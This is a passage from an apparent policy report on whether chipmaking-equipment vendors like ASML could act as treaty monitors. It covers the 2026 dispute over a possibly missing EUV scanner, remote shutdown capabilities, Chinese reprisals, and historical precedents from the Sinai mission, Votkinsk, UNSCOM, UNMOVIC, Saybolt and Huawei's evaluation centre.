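In a series of private meetings that began in April 2026, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, raised a more serious suspicion with ASML's leaders, that an EUV scanner might have reached China. Bloomberg reported the meetings on 19 June.

American officials made a second allegation besides the possible missing scanner. Several senior officials told Bloomberg anonymously that ASML had sent China equipment associated with EUV, including special systems for transporting the machines. They took this as a sign that the company was acting in bad faith. They refused to show any documents because the material was too sensitive, and they did not claim they could prove an EUV machine was running in China, according to TechSpot's *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China* (2026).

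ASML denied both. Shah, Dey and Peverieri reported the same day, in *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*, that the company told Reuters it had never shipped an EUV machine to China, or any component, module or equipment specially designed for one. After the April meeting, ASML had also circulated a document in Washington titled "No Indication of Any ASML EUV System in China". According to the document, 314 EUV machines were in use worldwide and 26 had been retired, none of them in China.

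ASML offered several reasons to believe the inventory, and each of them leaves a gap.

| What ASML told American officials or the press | Why it helps | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| It knows the exact location of all 340 machines | A full list would show whether one was missing | The public has seen only the totals |
| It automatically detects any interruption, odd behaviour or lost connection | A working machine could not easily vanish unnoticed | ASML reads the alarms itself, and a retired machine may not be connected |
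| Customers cannot move a machine without ASML's help | A customer could not secretly resell one | American officials allege that ASML sent transport equipment to China |
| A machine weighs about 180 tonnes and needs constant servicing | A stolen one would be hard to hide and harder to run | Individual parts are much easier to smuggle |

The retired machines are the weakest part of the inventory. They make up about 8% of the total, and the argument from continuous monitoring may not apply to them. ASML would have to use other records to show where each one went or what became of its parts. SMIC also once bought an EUV scanner that never left the Netherlands, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped*. A treaty inventory would need a category for machines that a customer has bought but never received.

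Outside experts mostly side with ASML on the larger allegation, that a whole machine reached China. The Economist's *Has China obtained the world's most important machine?* reports that many in the industry think this highly unlikely, though some believe that related components could have got there through ASML's suppliers or other third parties. People briefed on the American claim described it to the magazine as "unverified" yet "not unfounded". At the end of July, Gilli and colleagues noted that nobody had made supporting evidence public. *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) pointed out that Washington had aired similar suspicions before without producing evidence.

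China's own EUV programme is another possible explanation. Former ASML engineers reportedly helped to build the prototype in Shenzhen by studying components and reverse-engineering older machines. American intelligence could have mistaken signs of EUV equipment in China for signs of a stolen scanner, in which case the inventory would be accurate and the suspicion reasonable.

### What the Dutch government would and wouldn't confirm

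The Dutch government defended its export controls without vouching for ASML's figures. Sjoerdsma, the trade minister, travelled to Washington in late June to argue that the Netherlands enforced its rules strictly. On 2 July he told The Economist that his government was not investigating the American claim but would if there were anything to investigate.

A week later the minister gave written answers to Hoogeveen, a member of parliament who had asked whether the United States had shared any evidence and whether the government saw any basis for the accusation. He replied that the authorities act when enforcement gives them cause, and that they currently had none (Sjoerdsma, 2026, *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)*). He wouldn't say what information the two governments had exchanged and declined to assess ASML's statements, but he agreed that unproven allegations and foreign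 pressure should not steer Dutch export controls.

These answers are mildly favourable to ASML, because a government that had received convincing evidence of a missing scanner would probably have started an investigation. But the Netherlands also wants to protect its most valuable company, so Washington could discount the Dutch reassurance for the same reason it discounted ASML's. The minister also never said that Dutch officials had checked the inventory themselves.

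Neither government has announced a resolution. By late November the public argument had shifted to the MATCH Act. Sjoerdsma told parliament that the bill went "far, far too far" and might stop ASML from doing any business in China (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*).

### Why an inventory did not end the argument

Nobody has shown that ASML's inventory was wrong, but the episode shows that a vendor can give an accurate report and still not be believed, even by the government of a close ally.

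An American official could reasonably have doubted an ASML inventory that showed no missing machines. Suppose the official thinks there is a 10% chance that a machine is missing, and a 90% chance that ASML would notice if one were. If the official trusts ASML to report any loss it notices, a clean inventory lowers the estimate to about 1%. If the official thinks there is a 50% chance that ASML would conceal a loss to protect itself, the same inventory lowers the estimate only to about 6%. If the official is certain that ASML would conceal a loss, even a detailed inventory leaves the estimate at 10%.

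More detail would help only if it let someone else do the checking. That would be fairly easy for EUV scanners, which are in the fabs of a few companies in places friendly to the United States. More than a hundred are in Taiwan, according to Baazil and Koc. Washington could ask those companies to confirm the serial numbers of their machines, and send people to read the plates on a random sample. It could also compare the total with the records of Zeiss, which makes the mirrors, and Trumpf, which makes the lasers. Neither side has announced such a count.

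A treaty body would find DUV scanners in China harder to track, because second-hand sales and outside repairs have already left gaps in ASML's records, and foreigners can't read the machines' plates unless Beijing lets them in. If Washington wouldn't accept ASML's count of the machines the company tracks most closely, it is unlikely to accept an unaudited count of these scanners.

Some European officials and executives had a less charitable explanation for Washington's behaviour, The Economist reported. They suspected that the Trump administration wanted to push ASML into moving more of its business to the United States. Others pointed to the MATCH Act, which Congress was considering at the time. If the accusation was mainly a way to apply pressure, no inventory could have settled it, because Washington was not trying to find out whether it was true.

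A treaty could also reduce that problem slightly by requiring a party that disputes an inventory to name a site or a serial number within a fixed period and to show its evidence to the treaty body in confidence. A government with real intelligence might refuse in order to protect its sources, and the other parties would then have to guess whether it had any intelligence at all. But under such a rule, the vendor would at least not have to prove a negative indefinitely, as ASML had to in 2026.

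The quarrel could somewhat reassure Beijing, because senior American officials would be unlikely to accuse a company of bad faith if they considered it their agent. But the accusation also gave ASML a reason to prove its loyalty. A company that needs to regain Washington's trust may be more willing to share what it sees in China, which Baazil and Koc say happened in 2023.

### Remote shutdown

ASML defended itself in Washington by saying, in essence, that it constantly monitors every EUV scanner. Chinese officials would find that much less reassuring, particularly since ASML can reportedly also switch the machines off.

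ASML employees told Dutch officials that the company could remotely shut down its machines in Taiwan if China invaded, according to Baazil and Koc. A Taiwanese minister later confirmed that such a "kill switch" existed, perhaps hoping it would deter Beijing, and governments have included it in their war games. Baazil and Koc's account concerns the EUV scanners at TSMC. They don't explain how the shutdown would work or establish that ASML could do the same to a DUV scanner in Shanghai.

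The remote link that Gerhardt described is more limited, since the fab's operator must approve before ASML can take control of a screen. Both accounts could still be right, for example if a shutdown worked through a software update or an expired licence. A Chinese fab manager can't easily rule that out by inspecting the machine.

The ability to disable scanners remotely matters for a treaty even if nobody uses it. A monitor that reads data from a scanner might rely on the same connection that could carry a command to stop it. In a crisis over Taiwan, Chinese fabs would have strong reason to disconnect their scanners, and the other parties would lose the data when they were most worried about what China was doing. They might also take the lost connection as a sign of cheating. Hardware that lets data out of a fab and nothing in would reduce this risk. So would relying on people to read serial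 numbers, since that doesn't require a remote connection to the scanners.

### The summons of Nvidia

China has already acted on a similar worry about chips. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over what it called backdoor security risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with American export limits. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips. It also claimed that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It asked Nvidia for an explanation and supporting documents.

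The regulator published no evidence of a backdoor, and Nvidia denied that its chips had one. A few days later, its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that building backdoors or kill switches into chips would be a gift to hackers. By then, People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, had asked in a commentary how anyone could trust Nvidia.

Beijing may have had commercial motives. The summons came about two weeks after Washington agreed to let Nvidia resume H20 sales, when China also wanted its companies to buy domestic chips. But its worry about tracking had a basis. That May, members of both houses of Congress had introduced the Chip Security Act, which would have required location checks on exported AI chips and made suppliers report where their chips were.

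ASML told American officials in 2026 that it could locate its EUV machines and detect when one went silent. These capabilities would make an inventory more convincing to those officials, but they can also make the machines look more dangerous to China, whose regulator had objected to something close to them in Nvidia's case. The regulator was objecting to a function it thought was hidden, however, and Nvidia has since tried a more open approach. In December 2025 it announced optional monitoring software that customers install themselves, and promised to publish the code of the part that runs on their machines. China might accept a scanner link on similar terms if its own experts could read the code and see all the data that left the fab.

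### Companies that gathered evidence for other governments

TechInsights, a Canadian company, buys electronic products and takes their chips apart to see who made them and how. In 2023 it found an advanced SMIC chip in a Huawei phone. In 2024 it found a chip from TSMC in a Huawei AI processor, which suggested that someone had got round American export controls. On 9 October 2025 China's commerce ministry put TechInsights on its Unreliable Entity List. The notice barred organisations and people in China from dealing with the company, including by sending it data or sensitive information.

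TechInsights didn't need to enter a Chinese fab to make these discoveries, because it could examine products already on sale. An ASML engineer who reported an undeclared scanner would be revealing something far more sensitive. The listing also shows how quickly China can act, since a single notice closed off the company's sources in the country.

On 5 August 2026 China's commerce ministry barred organisations and individuals in China from doing business with seven American organisations, according to CMS's *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime* (2026). The ministry imposed countermeasures on Compliance Testing, a laboratory, for assisting US Federal Communications Commission actions against Chinese firms, according to a law-firm note from CTILS, *China's Export Control and Counter-Sanctions Regime* (2026). It listed Applied DNA Sciences, which has offered tests that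 trace where cotton was grown, and five others for assisting American measures against Chinese companies over alleged forced labour in Xinjiang.

These penalties can also apply to individuals. According to CMS, Chinese immigration authorities have had explicit power since September 2026 to refuse entry to foreigners on the country's sanctions lists. If China listed an engineer who had reported a violation, it could stop that engineer from returning to its fabs.

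No one seriously disputes that China took these measures, but their purpose is an open question. The ministry presented each case as a response to help that a company had given a foreign government, and that explanation fits the facts reasonably well. Testing laboratories and chip analysts routinely produce technical findings, but China acted against companies whose findings other governments had used, or could use, to penalise Chinese firms. On 19 August China's justice ministry repeated the step it had taken in the Nuctech case, this time over a European Commission investigation into a Chinese e-commerce company that wanted to buy a German electronics retailer.

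The consequences for a vendor of reporting what it sees in a Chinese fab therefore depend on who receives the report. If ASML reported a serial number to a treaty body that China had joined, it would be carrying out an agreement with Beijing, but if it sent the same number to the US Commerce Department, it would look like another TechInsights. The test of no private disclosure protects the vendor as well as the inspected state, because a company that can prove it told nobody else has a much better defence against a listing.

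None of these cases shows how China would treat a monitor that it had accepted and that then reported something damaging. China could also easily do without the companies it punished. ASML has kept selling and servicing machines in China even after giving Congress its customer records. But Chinese fabs still need ASML's scanners, so Beijing's tolerance is a poor guide to how it would act if they no longer needed them.

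On 5 August 2026, the commerce ministry also opened a national security investigation into imported printers and copiers that run system software developed abroad. This case, the first of its kind under China's revised trade law, may come closer to the toolmakers' position. Investigators can consider how much China depends on the foreign products and how well domestic manufacturers could replace them. A lithography scanner also runs foreign software and sends data abroad, but China can make its own printers far more easily than its own scanners. A similar case against ASML would do China much less harm in a few years' time, when it could more easily replace the company's scanners.

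### What Chinese officials and commentators say about ASML

Chinese officials have generally talked about ASML as a supplier they want to keep. When the commerce minister, Wang Wentao, met his Dutch counterpart in Beijing in March 2024, he asked the Netherlands to support companies in honouring their contracts and to keep the trade in lithography machines running normally. China has mostly directed its complaints about export controls at Washington, and sometimes at The Hague for going along with it. These statements concern sales, so they give little idea of whether Beijing would accept ASML's reports on Chinese fabs.

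The EUV dispute prompted one of the few Chinese comments on whether ASML can be trusted to keep its word. Asia Times (2026) reported that a columnist in Henan who writes as Cantonese Music Fountain argued that the company had no motive to smuggle a machine. He wrote that only a fool would risk the whole Chinese market or a worldwide export licence for one illegal sale. He thought it more likely that American officials had mistaken DUV equipment or spare parts for an EUV scanner, or wanted to build support for the MATCH Act.

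He is one commentator and doesn't speak for the government. But his argument rests on ASML's commercial interests, which are also why many Americans distrust the company. The argument also depends on ASML having a Chinese business to lose. If the MATCH Act ended most of that business, Washington would have less reason to suspect ASML of protecting its Chinese customers, and Beijing would have less reason to expect fair treatment from the company.

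## Private and partisan monitors in earlier agreements

No toolmaker has monitored a treaty, but governments have used private companies, and monitors with obvious loyalties, to check compliance with other agreements. Egypt and Israel let employees of a Texas electronics company watch the ground between their armies. The Soviet Union let employees of an American missile maker work at the gate of one of its missile plants. Iraq, by contrast, had good reason to distrust inspectors from the United Nations. In these cases, acceptance seems to have depended less on the monitor's loyalties than on what the parties had agreed it could do and who saw the results.

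### The Sinai passes, 1976–1980

After the 1973 war, Israel held the Giddi and Mitla passes, the main routes for an army crossing the Sinai desert. In September 1975 it agreed to withdraw from most of the area if someone would warn it when Egyptian forces moved in. Israel didn't want to rely on the United Nations alone, because a UN force had left the Sinai in 1967 when Egypt told it to, and war followed within weeks. Israel asked for Americans, and Egypt agreed. US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger later said that "we were not particularly anxious to play this role", according to a State Department history that the CIA released as *Genesis of the U.S. Sinai Support Mission* (2007).

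The United States was hardly neutral. According to Vannoni's *Sensors in the Sinai* (1998), American and Israeli officials also settled the details of their military relationship and of guarantees for Israel's oil supply on the last night of negotiations. But President Sadat hoped that American support would help Egypt recover territory, and the United States paid $13 million for an Egyptian surveillance station to match the one Israel already had near the Giddi Pass.

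The Sinai Field Mission began work in February 1976. Two years later it had 160 staff, 22 from the US government and 138 from E-Systems, a Dallas contractor. Only 34 of the E-Systems staff were directly involved in the monitoring. The others cooked, fixed vehicles and kept the generators running. Serving military and intelligence personnel could not take part, and GAO's *An Evaluation of the U.S. Early Warning System in the Sinai* (1977) found that the checks on staff seemed adequate to keep out anyone with intelligence ties. Even so, a National Security Agency specialist led the technical side of the site survey, the Pentagon supplied the sensors, and people who had retired from intelligence work before October 1975 could apply.

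Sensors buried near the ends of each pass picked up the vibrations of a passing vehicle, and an operator in a watch station identified it with binoculars or a night scope. If the movement broke the agreement, a State Department officer at the base camp wrote and signed a report, and teletype machines sent the same text to Egypt, Israel and the UN, usually within minutes. E-Systems employees helped prepare reports but didn't sign them. The Americans had first planned to pass messages through Egyptian and Israeli stations in the desert, but both governments insisted on a direct line to their own capitals.

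The sensors went off 200 times a day on average, or about 285,000 times in almost four years. Authorised traffic, aircraft, earth tremors and camels caused nearly all of these alerts. The mission reported 90 violations, of which it attributed 67 to Israel and 2 to Egypt. The rest involved unidentified aircraft or people.

By Calvert's reasoning, a friend of Israel that reports so many Israeli violations should be easy to believe, but the placement of the sensors may help explain the number. They lay right beside Israel's lines and about five miles from Egypt's, so a stray Israeli patrol would set them off at once, while a stray Egyptian one often wouldn't. All 90 violations were also minor, and reporting them carried little political risk for Washington, so it remains unknown whether the mission would have reported an Israeli tank column as promptly.

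Each party could check for itself, using its own surveillance station and reconnaissance flights. Operators told Vannoni that both sides also broke the rules on purpose to see whether the Americans would report it fairly. A chip treaty could copy this test. With the treaty body's agreement, China or the United States could leave a scanner out of a trial declaration and see whether the vendor's engineer reported the omission.

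Most of the mission's troubles were minor, such as rodents gnawing the cables and Bedouin herders stealing the batteries from a remote camera. A more serious problem was that the United States also photographed the area from reconnaissance flights and promised to share the results, but filtered them before passing them on. The flights therefore failed the test of no private disclosure, although the ground reports met it.

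Both governments came to like the arrangement and preferred an all-American staff to an international one. Egypt's foreign minister, Ismail Fahmy, had opposed the American presence but later praised it. In 1977 the mission asked whether people from other countries could fill some of its support jobs. Egypt and Israel both refused, saying that the mission had succeeded in large part because its staff were all American.

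Some well-placed observers thought the monitoring mattered little. General Ensio Siilasvuo, the Finn who coordinated the UN's peacekeeping missions in the region, wrote that the mission added very little security to what Israel's own devices and the UN patrols provided. GAO concluded that the surveillance was less important than the presence of Americans. Vannoni thinks Siilasvuo undervalued a system that monitored the most critical ground. But if the mission mainly showed that the United States backed the agreement, it is a weaker precedent for ASML, which could supply information but not a superpower's support.

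The rules for ending the mission addressed what had gone wrong in 1967. Washington could withdraw its staff only if they were in danger or no longer needed, and Egypt and Israel could end the mission only by joint request. When Soviet opposition ended the UN force's mandate in July 1979, the American mission stayed on and took over some of its work. The partisan monitor proved more durable than the international one because a single member of the Security Council could remove the UN force.

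The United States could still have left by declaring its people unsafe, and Congress had reserved a power to bring them home. The risk of withdrawal was tolerable in the Sinai, where the mission wasn't checking American forces. Under a chip treaty, the United States would be an inspected state, so it would have more reason to pull its companies out during a dispute.

### Votkinsk and Utah

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty also gave contractors a role, but its monitors did not claim to be neutral. The plant at Votkinsk in Russia had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and still assembled the SS-25, a longer-range missile that it allowed. The two looked alike from outside a closed canister, so the treaty let up to 30 American inspectors live at the site and check what came out of the gate. The Soviet Union received the same right at the Hercules plant in Magna,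 Utah. Both arrangements could run for 3 to 13 years, according to an official US history reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists.

Employees of Hughes Technical Services arrived in the Soviet Union in mid-August 1988 to operate and maintain the monitoring equipment. They worked under a commander from the On-Site Inspection Agency, part of the Pentagon. Hughes also made missiles for the US military, so the Soviet Union was admitting staff from a rival's arms industry. The Los Angeles Times' *25 Technicians ‘Willing to Sacrifice’ Will Go to the Soviet Union* described 12-hour shifts, seven days a week, for nine weeks at a time. More than 300 Hughes employees still sent in their résumés.

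A former inspector recalled the team's early routine in The American Conservative. Inspectors squeezed into railcars with clipboards and tape measures to check the size of the canisters. Eight times a year, at random, they asked the Soviets to open a canister and show them the missile.

An X-ray machine called CargoScan was supposed to check railcars without anyone opening a canister, but it arrived late. Jesse Helms and other American opponents of the treaty used the delay to argue that nobody could verify peace, according to The Moscow Times (2015). When the machine was ready in early 1990, the two sides quarrelled over how to use it, and the Soviets sent out several missiles unscanned before the dispute ended. The tape measures and opened canisters kept the treaty working in the meantime. A chip treaty that relied on remote data from scanners would need an equally simple fallback, such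 as a person reading serial numbers.

The American inspectors reported to Washington, as the Soviets expected. Moscow relied for protection on limits to what the Americans could examine and on its own team at the Hercules plant in Utah. If the Americans had invented violations or gone where they weren't allowed, the Soviets could have caused just as much trouble for Hercules.

Toolmakers can't offer that kind of protection, because the same Western and Japanese companies service the advanced fabs on both sides. Chinese inspectors in Intel's fabs would give Beijing something like the Soviet position in Utah, but a promise from ASML to treat everyone fairly would not. Hughes also had little reason to overlook a banned missile, because its customer was the Pentagon and it had no sales at Votkinsk to protect.

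### UNSCOM's hidden antennas

The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) should have been easier to trust than either American team. The Security Council created it after the 1991 Gulf War to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and it answered to the Council. But governments lent it much of its staff and equipment, and some inspectors stayed on their home countries' payrolls. Iraq cited this as a sign that they were spies, according to a Boston Globe report quoted by the media watchdog FAIR. The agency that ran the inspections at Votkinsk was also the Pentagon's official link to UNSCOM, according to the U.S. Government Manual (1996).

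UNSCOM knew about some of the American spying. It listened to the radio traffic of Iraq's security units with American help, because the units that guarded Saddam Hussein also helped to hide weapons. In 1998 a listening device sent everything it picked up by satellite to the NSA, which relayed only some of it back to UNSCOM, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Irish Times' *UN must `act firmly' on US spy charges*.

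*Annan Suspicious Of UNSCOM Role* (Gellman, 1999) reports that UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan had what he considered convincing evidence that this material helped American efforts to undermine the Iraqi government. Officials denied that UNSCOM and American intelligence had worked together to overthrow Saddam. They said inspectors had to penetrate the security units because those units concealed the weapons, according to a news report republished by Global Policy Forum. The same recording could easily have served both purposes, since a conversation about moving missile parts might also reveal where Saddam's bodyguards were.

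The United States also reportedly ran an operation that UNSCOM did not know about. Gellman (1999) reported in *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N* that American intelligence had placed agents and equipment in the inspection teams for three years. UNSCOM had a network that relayed pictures from cameras at Iraqi sites to its office in Baghdad. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, the American technicians who installed and ran the equipment hid antennas in it to intercept messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. These messages had nothing to do with UNSCOM's search for weapons.

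The evidence is stronger for the interception of coded radio traffic, which the Clinton administration confirmed, than for the hidden antennas, because Gellman's account of them relies on unnamed officials and classified documents. CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* reports that a White House spokesman acknowledged in March 1999 that the United States had gathered intelligence. He said that everything it did was meant to support UNSCOM and refused to comment on whether UNSCOM had been kept uninformed.

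If the account is right, the leaders of UNSCOM could have sworn honestly that they shared nothing with Washington and still have been wrong. A toolmaker such as ASML could likewise keep a promise not to pass on Chinese data while someone else read the data on the network that carried it, or through a component that a supplier had altered. Beijing would have to inspect the equipment, because ASML could vouch only for what it knew.

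Iraq had long called UNSCOM a tool of American intelligence, and in 1998 it stopped cooperating. The inspectors left that December, just before American and British aircraft bombed Iraq, and never returned. The newspaper reports appeared a few weeks later, so they didn't cause the breakdown, but they made it much harder for the inspectors to return. Arms Control Today said the reports might have "fatally undermined" UNSCOM's credibility.

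### UNMOVIC's staffing rules

The Security Council replaced UNSCOM in December 1999 with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Governments had lent UNSCOM most of its inspectors, but the UN recruited UNMOVIC's staff itself, from as many countries as it could, and paid them out of Iraqi oil revenue. They were international civil servants, and the UN Charter forbade them to take instructions from any government. Hans Blix, who led the commission, accepted information from intelligence agencies but insisted that the commission give them none in return.

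These rules addressed Iraq's complaints about payrolls and private disclosure. It is hard to say whether they persuaded Iraq, which admitted inspectors only in November 2002, when the United States was threatening to invade. UNMOVIC worked in the country for less than four months. It found no stockpiles of banned weapons, though it said many questions about old ones remained open. The United States invaded anyway, and its own search afterwards found no stockpiles either.

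UNMOVIC had better safeguards than UNSCOM and was broadly right, but it still couldn't convince the government that most needed convincing. ASML had a similar experience with its inventory of EUV machines. The staffing rules also didn't secure access. Iraq had kept UNMOVIC out for almost three years, and the inspectors had to leave in March 2003 because a war was about to start.

### A bribed oil inspector

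From 1996 the UN let Iraq sell oil despite sanctions, as long as the money went into a UN-controlled account and was spent mostly on food, medicine and other civilian goods. The UN hired Saybolt, a Dutch inspection company, to measure the oil. In its statement to the US Senate, Saybolt said it monitored crude oil at two export points and later also checked imports of spare parts for the oil industry. It reported to the UN, which paid it from the proceeds of Iraqi oil. Iraq therefore didn't pay its inspector directly, which was also one of the features that the researchers introduced in Gujarat.

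An inquiry under Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, found problems with how the UN chose Saybolt and with what one of the company's inspectors did. The inquiry's February 2005 report found "convincing and uncontested evidence" that politics had overridden the UN's own rules in the awards to Saybolt and two other contractors, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Volcker Probe Finds ‘Tainted’ Deals in ‘Oil-for-Food’ Program*. Saybolt was therefore vulnerable from the start, however well it did its work, because anyone who disliked its reports could point to how it got the job.

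In October 2005 the Independent Inquiry Committee's *Report on Programme Manipulation* described the bribery of a Saybolt inspector involving the tanker Essex. Twice in 2001 the ship loaded its approved cargo, the inspectors certified the amount, and the ship then took on extra oil that didn't appear in the UN's accounts. The extra oil totaled about half a million barrels, worth roughly $10 million. US Senate investigators put the bribes at a little over $100,000, or about 1% of the extra oil's value. The scheme came to light because the ship's captain reported it.

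Paying Saybolt centrally removed the company's direct dependence on Iraq, but it did not stop anyone from bribing its inspector at the dock. The Gujarat scheme combined central payment with repeat measurements by other people. A second measurement just before the Essex sailed would have exposed the extra oil.

Iraq had made much more money in ways that Saybolt had no duty to monitor. More than half of the 4,500 companies that did business with Iraq under the programme paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Massive Fraud in Iraq Oil Program*. Even an honest inspector with a gauge would have missed these payments, because they went through contracts and bank accounts. A narrow task makes a monitor easier to accept, but it also lets cheats know what the monitor won't check. A vendor that only confirmed the serial numbers of its own scanners would similarly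 miss a fab full of Chinese machines.

### Huawei's own examiners

British telephone companies began using equipment from Huawei, the Chinese manufacturer, in the 2000s, and the British government worried that the equipment might contain dangerous flaws or hidden means of access. In 2010 Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, where its own employees, with British security clearances, examined its hardware and software for the government's benefit. Of the six cases, this comes closest to a vendor acting as a monitor, although Huawei was judged on its own products and ASML would report on its customers.

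In 2013, Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee doubted that the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) was independent enough. It wanted the staff to work for GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, or at least for the government to have more say in hiring and oversight, according to the UK government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013). The government left the staff on Huawei's payroll, mainly because they needed full access to the company's code and engineers. It set up an oversight board under a senior GCHQ official and gave GCHQ a leading role in senior appointments. The accountants Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters and in 2018 found no major concerns, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board.

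The examiners did find fault with their employer. In 2018 the board said it could offer "only limited assurance" that Britain had contained the risks, according to ITPro's *UK gov*. A year later it described "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering and security competence, but did not believe Chinese state interference had caused them, according to Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019). In 2020 it saw only limited progress in fixing them, according to Computer Weekly's *NCSC sees no ‘significant improvement’ in Huawei’s overall security practices*.

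This is good evidence that a company's employees can produce findings that hurt its sales, but weaker evidence that they would expose something worse. Careless code is embarrassing, but proof of deliberate spying could have ended Huawei's business in Europe, and the centre never had to decide whether to report such proof. The board, not Huawei, decided what to publish. A toolmaker's staff might likewise readily report a clerical error in a Chinese declaration but hesitate to report an undeclared fab.

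The centre also struggled to confirm that the code it had examined was the code running in British networks. A chip treaty would have the same technical problem. If Chinese experts approved the software that sends data out of a scanner, they would need to check that the fab's machines were running only that version.

Britain's restrictions on Huawei in 2020 had little to do with the centre's latest findings. In May the United States extended its Foreign Direct Product Rule to cut Huawei off from chips made with American technology. British officials concluded that they could no longer be confident about what would go into Huawei's equipment. In July the government banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of the year and ordered operators to remove what they had by 2027. The HCSEC Oversight Board had no input into that year's policy decisions, according to its *Annual Report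 2020* (2020). The United States had no part in running the centre but still changed its prospects, and it could use the same rule on ASML.

The examiners kept examining the equipment still in use. By 2021 they worked for a separate company, which Huawei still owned indirectly, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021*. The UK government later closed the board and said it had "stronger departmental governance arrangements" in its place, according to TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*.

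### How the monitors did on the four tests

None of these monitors passed all four tests of neutrality.

| Monitor | Accuracy | Equal treatment | No private disclosure | Access that one side cannot end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinai Field Mission | Good on minor violations; no major one arose | Same procedures for both, but sensors closer to Israel's lines | Yes for ground reports, no for aerial photographs | Egypt or Israel could not end it alone; the United States could |
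| Votkinsk inspectors | Direct checks of missiles leaving the plant | Matching Soviet right in Utah | None expected; each team worked for its own government | A treaty right, but either side could leave the treaty |
| UNSCOM | Found and destroyed many weapons | Only Iraq inspected | Failed | Failed |
| UNMOVIC | Found no stockpiles, and later searches agreed | Only Iraq inspected | Much stronger rules, in force on the ground for under four months | Failed |
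| Saybolt | Corrupted in at least one scheme | Only Iraq inspected | No known failure | Depended on the Security Council |
| Huawei centre | Critical of its owner | No equivalent for Ericsson or Nokia | Published summaries, with sensitive details for officials | Huawei or Britain could end it |

Access was the hardest problem for all the monitors. Even the Sinai mission, with its careful exit clause, depended on one government's willingness to stay. The UN monitors did no better than the national ones, and arguably worse. A chip treaty that replaced ASML with an international secretariat would still have to deal with any party that wanted to stop the inspections.

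The Soviet Union accepted the Votkinsk inspectors even though they completely failed the test of no private disclosure, while UNSCOM's failure on the same test did lasting damage. The outcomes differed because Moscow knew who would read the American reports and had agreed to it, whereas Iraq had agreed to inspections by the UN. Private disclosure seems to do the most harm when a monitor has promised not to do it. A vendor that openly reported to Washington might therefore cause less of a scandal than one caught doing so secretly, but Beijing would want something equally valuable in return.

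### What the accepted monitors had in common

The parties to the Sinai and INF agreements had consented more fully than Iraq had. Egypt and Israel asked for the American mission, and Kissinger became convinced that there would be no agreement without it. Washington and Moscow each wanted the other's missiles gone. Iraq accepted UNSCOM after losing a war, and UNSCOM's success offered it little except the hope that sanctions would end. China and the United States would be more like Egypt and Israel if each thought the treaty made it safer, and more like Iraq if either had joined under pressure.

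Reciprocity and simultaneous reporting appear to have been partial substitutes for each other. The two superpowers didn't need to receive the same report simultaneously, because each had its own inspectors at the other's plant. Egypt and Israel had no inspectors in each other's stations, so they relied on Americans who gave both the same report at once. Toolmakers can't provide reciprocity by themselves, so simultaneous reporting matters more for them. If ASML's findings reached Beijing, Washington and the treaty body together, Beijing would at least know what the official report said, though not whether anyone had sent a fuller one elsewhere.

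The successful monitors also had a narrow task with a factual answer, such as whether a vehicle was in the Sinai pass or whether a canister held an SS-25. The State Department history says of the Sinai rules that "a violation either occurs or does not occur". UNSCOM had to work out what a secretive government had hidden and where, which drew it towards the people guarding Saddam. Confirming a scanner's serial number is like the work in the Sinai, while searching China for an undeclared fab is much more like UNSCOM's work. A vendor that took on both jobs could become unwelcome for the first because of the second.

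In the Sinai and at Votkinsk, contractors did much of the technical work, but government officials were answerable for it. A diplomat signed the Sinai reports, and an officer of the inspection agency commanded the Hughes staff. A joint commission under a UN chairman dealt with violations in the Sinai, so the people who watched the sensors didn't have to decide the consequences. At the Huawei centre, company employees similarly did the analysis and a government-led board issued the conclusions. On the Essex, by contrast, the UN relied on a certificate from the inspector who had taken the bribe.

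The parties also had other sources of information. Egypt and Israel had their own stations and aircraft, and the superpowers had satellites, so each could catch a monitor telling at least some kinds of lies. Lies about scanners would be harder to catch, because a satellite can't see through the roof of a fab.

### What six cases can support

These cases are well documented, and people remember them because they went strikingly well or badly, so they are not a representative sample. They leave out the large permanent inspectorates, such as the nuclear and chemical weapons agencies, and arrangements for sharing data, such as the Open Skies flights and the network that detects nuclear tests. They also leave out agreements that never happened because nobody could find an acceptable monitor, which would be the most relevant failures.

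The features of the successes also occurred together. The Sinai mission had consent, equal procedures, simultaneous reports, a narrow task and two parties who wanted peace, while UNSCOM had almost none of these. With so few cases, nobody can tell which feature led to success, or whether the wish for peace explains the others. Vannoni says that states generally keep arms control agreements when it is in their political interest, and that monitoring serves only as a check. On that view, good monitoring in the Sinai was partly a result of good relations.

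Six cases are enough to refute a sweeping claim. Votkinsk shows that a state can accept monitors from a rival's arms industry. UNSCOM shows that working for the UN does not guarantee that inspectors are trustworthy, and the Huawei centre shows that a vendor's employees will sometimes report against it.

These cases do not show that China would accept ASML under similar rules. E-Systems and Hughes worked for the US government and had no large business with the states they monitored. The Huawei examiners worked for a company with sales at stake, but they were examining that company's own products in a country that had invited them to find faults. None of these monitors had to report a serious secret violation by a government that was also a major customer of their employer.

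## Sending international inspectors with vendor engineers

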